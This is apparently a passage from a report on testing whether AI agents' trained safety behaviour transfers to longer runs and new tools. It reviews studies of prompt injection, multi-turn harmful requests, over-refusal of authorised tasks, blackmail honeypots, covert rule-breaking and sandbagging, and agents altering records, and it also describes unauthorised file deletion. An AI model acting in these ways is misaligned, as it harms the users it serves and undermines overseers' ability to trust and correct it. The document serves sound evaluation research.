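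The same approach applies to rules. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an incident in which an email agent, instructed never to respond to requests from outside the organisation, answered a polite outside inquiry after hundreds of turns of routine work. They conclude that the agent had stopped attending to the instruction, which was still in its context. They may be right, but the inquiry might have been unusually persuasive. An evaluator would have to send the same message at turn 5 and turn 500 to find out.

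If the agent broke the rule only at turn 500, the evaluator could clear its history at turn 499 and repeat the test. But this also removes useful information, so the agent might break the rule because it no longer knows which senders are colleagues. The evaluator could instead replace the history with harmless text of equal length, but the invented messages may contradict what is in the mailbox. In either case, the evaluator has to restore the mailbox to the same state, or the agent's earlier changes will affect the result.

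### Swapping the interface and equalising budgets

To separate unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar effects, the company could test three versions of its deletion tool. The first is the original "delete_file". The second is called "remove_item" but does the same thing. The third is also called "remove_item" but deletes the file's backup copies as well. A difference in the agent's behavior between the first two would come from the wording. A difference between the second and third would come mainly from the new effect, since the name and number of calls stay the same.

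Some differences remain even in this design. The third tool needs an extra sentence in its description, and the assistant may be more careful because the sentence mentions backups. Unfamiliar wording may also cause retries, which make the run longer. It is better for the company to keep every run and report the retries, because including only runs with the same number of calls would drop the runs in which the wording caused trouble.

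A fixed limit on calls or time also makes long tasks harder, because the agent can run out before it finishes. Of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to agents in part of the benchmark, 31% were timeouts. Suppose the company tests four stages separately with 20 calls each, then gives the assistant 40 calls for the whole job. A lower success rate on the whole job would prove little, because the separate tests allowed 80 calls in total. Allowing 80 calls for the whole job would match that total, but the assistant could then spend 50 of them on one difficult stage, which the separate tests didn't allow. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting results with equal budgets per stage and with equal total budgets where possible.

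A new tool can also change how many calls each deletion takes. The transaction version takes more, so the company can't match both the number of calls and the number of deletions across versions. For a safety test, it should probably give the assistant enough calls to reach every deletion decision. Otherwise a slow assistant may have no violations late in the job only because it never reached the later decisions.

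The scaffold, including its rules for retries and summaries, should stay the same across all conditions. *CEO-Bench* ran the same models in its own simple scaffold and in the coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. In the coding scaffolds, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse. A company that changed its scaffold when it added a tool could easily mistake the scaffold's effect for the tool's.

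### A two-by-two test

With these controls in place, the company can test length and tool novelty in all four combinations. Suppose it matches the difficulty of the decisions and finds these invented rates of unauthorised deletion per opportunity:

| | Familiar tools | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Short jobs | 1% | 2% |
| Long jobs | 1.5% | 6% |

A company that tested only short jobs with familiar tools and long jobs with the new tool would see the rate rise from 1% to 6%, but couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to length and how much to the tool. The rate might be 6% with the new tool even in short jobs, or 6% in long jobs even with familiar tools.

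The other two cells narrow this down. Length alone adds half a percentage point, and the new tool alone adds one. If the two effects simply add, the rate for long jobs with the new tool should be

$$1\% + 0.5\% + 1\% = 2.5\%$$

If they multiply, length raises the rate by a factor of 1.5 and the new tool doubles it, so the expected rate is

$$1\% \times 1.5 \times 2 = 3\%$$

The measured rate is 6%, at least twice what either calculation predicts. The new tool is more dangerous in long jobs than its separate effect suggests, which statisticians call an interaction. This may be because the assistant knows the familiar tools from training but depends on a description of the new one, which is near the start of its input and gets further away as the job continues. The four rates don't establish this explanation, but they do support allowing the new tool only in short jobs, where the rate is 2%.

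Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the last cell had been 3%, the effects would have multiplied exactly, but the rate would still have been half a point higher than if they had added. The company should therefore choose its scale before it collects the data. The additive scale is the natural choice if the company cares about the number of extra files lost, because each percentage point means one more unauthorised deletion per 100 opportunities.

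This design fixes the difficulty of decisions, so the results apply only at that level. Including both easy and hard decisions would double the number of cells to eight. For coding agents, Peng and colleagues suggest a comparable design that crosses difficulty with dependency depth. The easiest cell has independent repairs with tests that identify the fault. The hardest has a migration across several modules with little feedback and difficult recovery. The other two are independent repairs with ambiguous failures and a migration with clear checks after each stage.

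### How many opportunities the test needs

Small percentages require large samples. A standard test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. The number of independent opportunities needed in each of two groups is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

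where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two violation rates. To tell 3% from 6%, the company needs about 750 opportunities per group, or 1,500 in total.

This understates what the two-by-two test requires. The company can't sample the 3% directly, because it is a prediction from the rates in three other cells, each of which is uncertain. With the rates in the table, detecting the departure from the additive prediction takes about 650 opportunities in each of the four cells, or 2,600 in total. Detecting the departure from the multiplicative prediction takes about 3,750 per cell, or 15,000 in total. The multiplicative test needs many more because ratios of small rates are unstable. At a rate of 1%, 750 opportunities produce only seven or eight violations, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

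Opportunities in the same run are rarely independent, which raises the required number again. If each long run contains 40 opportunities, the company could collect 750 from 19 runs. But if an assistant that deletes one file without asking is more likely to delete the next without asking too, those runs provide less information than 750 independent decisions would. With $m$ opportunities per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes this factor almost 3, so the company would need about 2,200 opportunities, from 55 runs.

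Adding runs doesn't help with every source of variation. If all the opportunities in the new-tool cells involve the same sync tool, the results are about that tool, and a claim about new tools in general needs several of them. The training process varies as well. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16-call workflows with either the full or the shorter display, tested each version with both displays, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds:

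| Seed | Trained and tested on full | Trained on full, tested on shorter | Trained on shorter, tested on full | Trained and tested on shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Second | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Third | 35 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The interaction here is the effect of switching from the shorter test display to the full one after training on the full display, minus the effect of the same switch after training on the shorter display. For the first seed, the switch raised success by 42 percentage points after training on the full display and lowered it by 100 after training on the shorter one, so the interaction was 142 points. For the other two seeds it was 98 and 78 points. For all three seeds, models trained on the shorter display failed completely with the full one. But a study with only the first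 seed would have suggested that models trained on the full display do badly with the shorter one, which the results for the other two seeds contradict. The company has probably trained its assistant only once, so its test results would apply to that assistant and not to the training method.

### Whether controlled tests are too artificial

Tests this controlled may have little to do with real work. In the workflows that Nie and colleagues used, the agent chose between two ready-made calls, didn't have to remember anything and could never damage a table with a mistake. A real client's job combines vague instructions, old files and colleagues who change things halfway through. An effect that appears only after an experimenter removes these features may not matter in an office, and the features may be what causes violations.

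Peng and colleagues reply that deployment tests and diagnostic tests have different purposes. A deployment test measures whether the whole system works under realistic conditions, so it doesn't need to establish whether length or difficulty caused a failure. Finding the cause requires a diagnostic test with controlled comparisons. Peng and colleagues object only when researchers use a deployment result as evidence for a particular cause, as someone might do with the compaction figures from SWE-Marathon.

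This is a good answer for an artificial test, but the cause it identifies may not operate elsewhere. Nie and colleagues' own results differed between two experiments. In the table workflows, training on the shorter display left the model unable to use the full one, whereas in ScienceWorld, similar training improved the model's choice of actions with both displays. The experiments used different models and constructed the shorter display differently, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

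The company can make its diagnostic test more realistic by starting from real jobs. It could restore the files and messages from a client's job to a point where the assistant was about to decide on a deletion, then change only the length of the history or only the tool. This preserves the job's vague instructions and old files, but the company must be able to restore the client's drive exactly. The test would also include the real mix of decisions in the client's work, which the company would have to guess if it invented the tasks.

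## Judging claims that safe behaviour carries over

If the company announces that its assistant never deleted a file without permission on "longer tasks with new tools", it is making an argument with four premises:

1. The test runs were longer than any training run on a named measure of length.
2. The tools were new in a named sense, such as having an effect that no tool in safety training had.
3. The decisions were about as difficult as those in training, and the agent was competent enough to break the rule.
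4. The agent broke the rule at no larger a share of its opportunities than under training conditions.

The conclusion is that the trained behaviour extends to runs of that length and tools of that kind. A claim about length alone doesn't need the premise about tools, and vice versa, but either claim needs the remaining two premises.

### Whether the runs were longer

OpenAI's existing evaluations missed some failures of its long-running model, which shows why claims of safe behaviour need checking on longer runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It now recommends that evaluations use runs as long as those in real deployment. But OpenAI doesn't state how long the runs were or how often the model ignored instructions before and after the training, so outsiders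 can't tell how far the improvement extends.

A study can describe its tasks as long without testing models on longer tasks than they were trained on. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent's tools will return, such as an email or a database record. The paper calls its tasks "long-horizon", which is fair compared with older benchmarks. But the training tasks averaged 14.85 steps and the test tasks 15.56, so length barely changed. The trained models were also tested on AgentDojo, a hand-built benchmark of the same type of attack, where tasks average only 4.19 steps.

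Even when a test run is longer than the training runs, a sceptic can object that it is longer on the wrong measure. Runs have so many measurable properties that a developer can nearly always find one on which the test exceeds training. To answer this objection, the developer can choose a measure that fits a suspected cause before the test, as described earlier, and report the training maximum on that measure.

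The maximum run length should come from the examples that taught the rule. Suppose the assistant's ordinary training included runs of 40 calls, but the company taught the deletion rule only in runs of up to 12. A 30-call test would then go beyond the lengths at which the rule was taught, even though the assistant has had plenty of practice with 30-call jobs.

### Whether the tools were new

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of safety training on unfamiliar tools. It presents ReDiR, a defence against harmful tasks that a user spreads over several harmless-looking requests. Before each action, a lightly modified copy of the model reads the run so far and condenses it into eight vectors. The original model, whose parameters don't change, reads these vectors along with the history. The researchers trained ReDiR on 55 tasks with file-system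 tools and tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a database, a code-hosting site and an online shop.

In the new domains, ReDiR cut the share of harmful tasks that the agent completed from 59% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 41% to zero for Ministral-3-8B and from 63% to 7% for Gemma-4-E4B. The interfaces, tool functions and task content all changed together, so if ReDiR had failed, we couldn't have told which change was responsible. This matters less because it succeeded, and the result is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on the names and formats of the file-system tools.

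A better objection is that a new domain may contain few tools that do anything new. A terminal, for example, can delete the same files as a file-system tool. All the tasks also come from one benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which spreads harmful requests over several turns in the same few ways in every domain. ReDiR may have learned to recognise these patterns and stop, which would transfer easily to any tool. The office assistant's task is different because the user's request is usually legitimate, and the assistant has to notice when one of its own actions needs permission.

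In a study of "unlearning", *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold certain facts, for example about a public figure, even when a web search would return them. In one of two different tests with unseen tools, they replaced several search tools with others of the same type, such as one web-search service with another. They scored how much of the withheld answer the agent revealed. Training lowered this score from 68.6 to 47.5 with the original tools and from 64.0 to 46.7 with the replacements. The restraint carried over almost completely, but the new tools did the same job as the old ones.

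The second test measured whether the model could still do ordinary work with four families of tools that were absent from the restraint training: airline booking, project management, spreadsheet editing and a simulated command line. The model solved 35 of 40 tasks, compared with 37 before the restraint training. This is fair evidence that the training hadn't made the model avoid tools in general. However, none of these tasks gave the model a fact to withhold, so the test provides no evidence about restraint. The two results together therefore don't show that restraint carries over to unseen tool families.

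As with the company's sync tool, the relevant number is how often the agent had a reason to cause the effect that matters, and it is zero for all four families.

### Whether difficulty and competence were comparable

Mou and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested, was less affected by planted instructions than several stronger models. They attribute this to its weaker ability to follow instructions, so its incompetence could be mistaken for restraint.

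Their training experiment shows how such a difference in competence can hide a real improvement. These are Qwen3-4B's scores in the 28 test environments:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Users' tasks | Attackers' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on successful runs | 67% | 30% |
| Full security training | 71% | 23% |

Full security training lowered the attackers' success by only two points compared with the untrained model, but the untrained model was bad at completing anyone's tasks. The reduction was seven points compared with the fine-tuned model, which was nearly as competent as the fully trained one. Greater competence doesn't always help attackers, though. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the same fine-tuning improved performance on the users' tasks and lowered the attackers' success from 36% to 23%.

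Dai and colleagues guard against the problem by counting safe stops separately from completed attacks. In the administration pages of the online shop, Ministral without ReDiR completed five of 30 harmful tasks and stopped safely in only five. The other 20 runs ended in neither way, which can happen when an agent runs out of time or produces invalid actions, so counting only completed attacks could make the model look safer than it was. With ReDiR, the model stopped safely in all 30.

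An agent can also avoid violations by refusing too much. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, wrote sets of tasks that share the same tools and workflow but differ in how risky they look and in whether the user has authorised the action. They found this pattern in several leading models:

| Model | Unauthorised, routine-looking tasks handled safely | Authorised, risky-looking tasks completed |
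|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 78.7% | 4.6% |

If GPT-5.5 never misused a new deletion tool, it might be recognising which deletions the user had authorised or avoiding anything that looks like deletion. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed hardly any tasks, so its safety score is probably due in large part to incompetence. These figures come from a simulated environment in which a language model generates the tools' responses, so they may not match what the models would do with real software.

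The remedy is to test the same decision with and without permission, as proposed earlier for the assistant's sync tool. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they checked ReDiR for unnecessary refusals and found none in 50 harmless tasks. Only 30 of those tasks were in new domains, and they covered just three of the eight. With no refusals in 30 tasks, the true refusal rate could still be almost 10%.

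Comparing rates across domains also requires the domains to be about equally difficult. Gemma with ReDiR completed 13% of the harmful file-system tasks and 7% of those in the new domains. ReDiR is unlikely to work better on tools it never trained on, particularly since 55 of the 70 file-system tasks were used to train it. Gemma without ReDiR also completed more of the file-system tasks, so they were probably easier. Comparing results with and without ReDiR within each domain avoids this problem.

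### Whether the rate stayed the same

A test that finds no increase in violations may have been too small to detect one. To see whether a longer history would weaken ReDiR, Dai and colleagues inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. Attacks succeeded in two or three of 30 tasks at every length, and they concluded that ReDiR did not systematically weaken. But two successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate from 1% to 22%.

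The total also combines results that moved in opposite directions. In the file-system tasks, attacks succeeded in none of ten cases without the extra requests and in two or three of ten with them. In the terminal and database tasks, attacks succeeded in one of ten cases per domain without the extra requests and in none with them. These differences may well be noise, but ten tasks per domain are too few to tell. Adding eight requests also brings a task only slightly closer to the length of a 200-call job.

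A developer can answer the objection about sample size by choosing the largest acceptable increase in the violation rate in advance and collecting enough data to rule out anything larger. Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is 1% in both short and long runs, and the developer wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. The earlier sample-size formula then gives about 1,200 independent opportunities in each condition. This calculation uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an increase matters, and the one-point limit instead of the difference between the rates.

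More data won't help if the misbehaviour rate is low because the test resembles the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt an agent to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them before the training. Training on tens of millions of tokens of similar scenarios, with carefully reasoned responses, reduced this to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour on a separate set of automated audits.

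The researchers then tried training on chats in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These chats involve no tools, and the user has to decide what to do. Three million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like training had. The resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour, so the training that was less like the test produced the broader improvement.

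A transfer claim is more convincing if the developer reports at least one test that it didn't use to design the training. Even then, problems may appear elsewhere. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic found other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts.

### Other situations and other scaffolds

Safe behaviour can fail to carry over to a new situation or to new software around the model, and evidence that it carries over to one is not evidence that it carries over to the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young draw this distinction when they criticise tests that ask a model how it would behave. Such tests assume that behaviour in some situations indicates behaviour in others ("situation-generalization"), and that a model's answers to written scenarios indicate what it will do as part of a working agent ("scaffold-generalization").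 The second assumption can fail because an agent receives different inputs, can produce different outputs, interacts with its environment and processes information differently.

The same distinction applies when a company moves an agent to a new scaffold. The situation changes if the agent switches from filing invoices to filing contracts in the same software, and the scaffold changes if the agent still files invoices but the company replaces the software. A new tool can change either. A renamed deletion tool mainly changes how the scaffold presents the situation, while a sync tool changes what can happen in it.

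Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the scaffold by running the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. DeepSeek V4 Pro was unsafe on 16.4% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks by itself, but on only 5.7% in a scaffold called DeepSeek Harness. It also completed fewer of the risky-looking authorised tasks in that scaffold, 45.6% instead of 55.9%. GPT-5.5 was almost equally safe in all three scaffolds tested, but it completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks in one called OpenClaw and 28.1% in Codex. A company that reports a violation rate should therefore name the scaffold, because a different one could change the rate by a factor of three.

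To separate the effect of the agent software from that of the tools, Chen and colleagues also ran the model inside the software with every tool switched off. For a model that had unlearned the facts but had no restraint training, the leakage score was 44.6 outside the agent software, 45.8 inside it without tools and 68.6 with tools. Nearly all the increase came from the tools. After restraint training, turning the tools on raised the score by only 2.4 points. This control takes little extra work, and any developer who adds tools and new agent software at the same time could use it.

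ReDiR's AgentDojo test changed the scaffold, the tools and the type of attack at once, with attacks coming from planted instructions rather than from the user. Attack success fell from 21% to 13% with Qwen and from 17% to 12% with Ministral, much smaller reductions than in the eight domains. The new type of attack is a likely reason, but the design can't rule out the scaffold.

Developers also disagree about how well training on text and chat carries over to agents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved either well or badly. The training shifted answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios in the expected direction. But the two versions usually scored about the same in chat tests, and in agentic tests neither differed significantly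 on average from a model trained without the extra documents.

The agentic tests included part of Apollo Research's suite for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Schoen and colleagues presented the suite in 2025 in connection with OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. If a developer trains a model directly against covert actions, a low score on the suite is evidence of transfer only for scenarios left out of the training. This is less of a worry in the document experiment because the extra training used fictional texts instead of agent runs.

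Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also reports that if a model first trains on documents about its intended values, later training on simple one-turn chats can improve its behaviour in complex agentic settings. The results may differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's documents explained principles, while OpenAI's mainly depicted choices in particular scenarios. But the models, later training and tests also differed, and OpenAI expects that other kinds of documents might work better.

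When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour took place in chats without tools. Adding tool definitions to these chats substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This fits Wiles and colleagues' point that a model can learn to ignore an attribute only if it varies in training. However, the researchers made the system prompts more varied at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement.

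### Published claims side by side

The table applies the premises to these studies. A result can be valuable even if it supports only a narrow claim.

| Study | What was held out | By which measure | What else changed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Eight tool domains | Domain label | Interfaces, functions and task content | Stopping one type of attack carries over to other toolsets |
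| Mou and colleagues | 28 environments, after training in 60 others | Separate environments, with nearly equal task length | Tools and data, though one generator made both sets | Resistance carries over to similar environments, but the main test did not involve longer runs |
| Chen and colleagues, replaced tools | Search services | Product, with the same function | Content of the search results | Restraint survives a change of supplier |
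| Chen and colleagues, new families | Four tool families | Type of tool | Tasks gave no occasion for restraint | Ordinary tool use survives the training |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Agentic honeypots, after training on advice | Format, and who faces the dilemma | Tools and subject matter | Good reasoning in chats can improve conduct as an agent, over an unmeasured distance |
| OpenAI, documents | Chat and agentic tests | Informal distance from the documents | Format, tasks and tools | The effect of these documents didn't reach agents |
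| OpenAI, long-running model | Longer runs | Not stated | Not stated | Training to remember instructions can help, over an unknown range |

Mou and colleagues' result extends a little further than the table shows. Their training also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, from 29% to 18% with Qwen3-8B. Different developers built that benchmark, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the generator that made the training environments.

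None of these studies supports a claim that restraint carries over to both longer runs and tools with new consequences. Dai and colleagues come closest because they tested other tools and, separately, slightly longer histories. But they didn't set out to find tools with new consequences.

### What a claim has to declare

Readers can judge a transfer claim even if the developer can't publish its training data. They need only the range covered by the examples that taught the rule, which the developer can give in a few numbers and a short list of tools. The facts below let a reader check each premise. The company repeats its two-by-two test with one scored deletion decision per job, so that the decisions are independent, and finds the same invented rates as before.

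| Fact to declare | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Rule, and what counts as breaking it | Attempting any call that would permanently remove a file without permission, including by replacing or syncing files |
| Range in the training that taught the rule | At most 40 calls and 23,500 visible tokens, with "delete_file" as the only tool that the examples treated as destructive |
| Values in the test | Decisions before call 40 or from call 150 onwards (at least 78,500 visible tokens), with "delete_file" or with "sync_folder", which deletes unmatched backup files |
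| What stayed the same | The model, a scaffold that keeps the full history, and the difficulty of decisions from a clean start |
| Competence | At least 95% of deletions completed in every combination when the user had approved them |
| Largest acceptable increase, chosen in advance | 1.5 percentage points |
| Violations, short jobs | 12 of 1,200 with "delete_file" and 24 of 1,200 with "sync_folder" |
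| Violations, long jobs | 18 of 1,200 with "delete_file" and 72 of 1,200 with "sync_folder" |

These results require separate claims about longer tasks and new tools. With the familiar deletion tool, the rate rises from 1% in short jobs to 1.5% in long ones. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 1.4 points, just under the company's limit, so the company can claim that the rule carries over to jobs of this length in this scaffold.

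The rate is 2% in short jobs with the sync tool. The interval for the increase over the familiar tool reaches almost two points, so the company can't yet claim that the rule carries over to the new tool and would need more tests to find out. The rate is 6% in long jobs with the sync tool, at least 3.5 points higher than in short jobs with the familiar tool, so the company has to report that the rule does not carry over.
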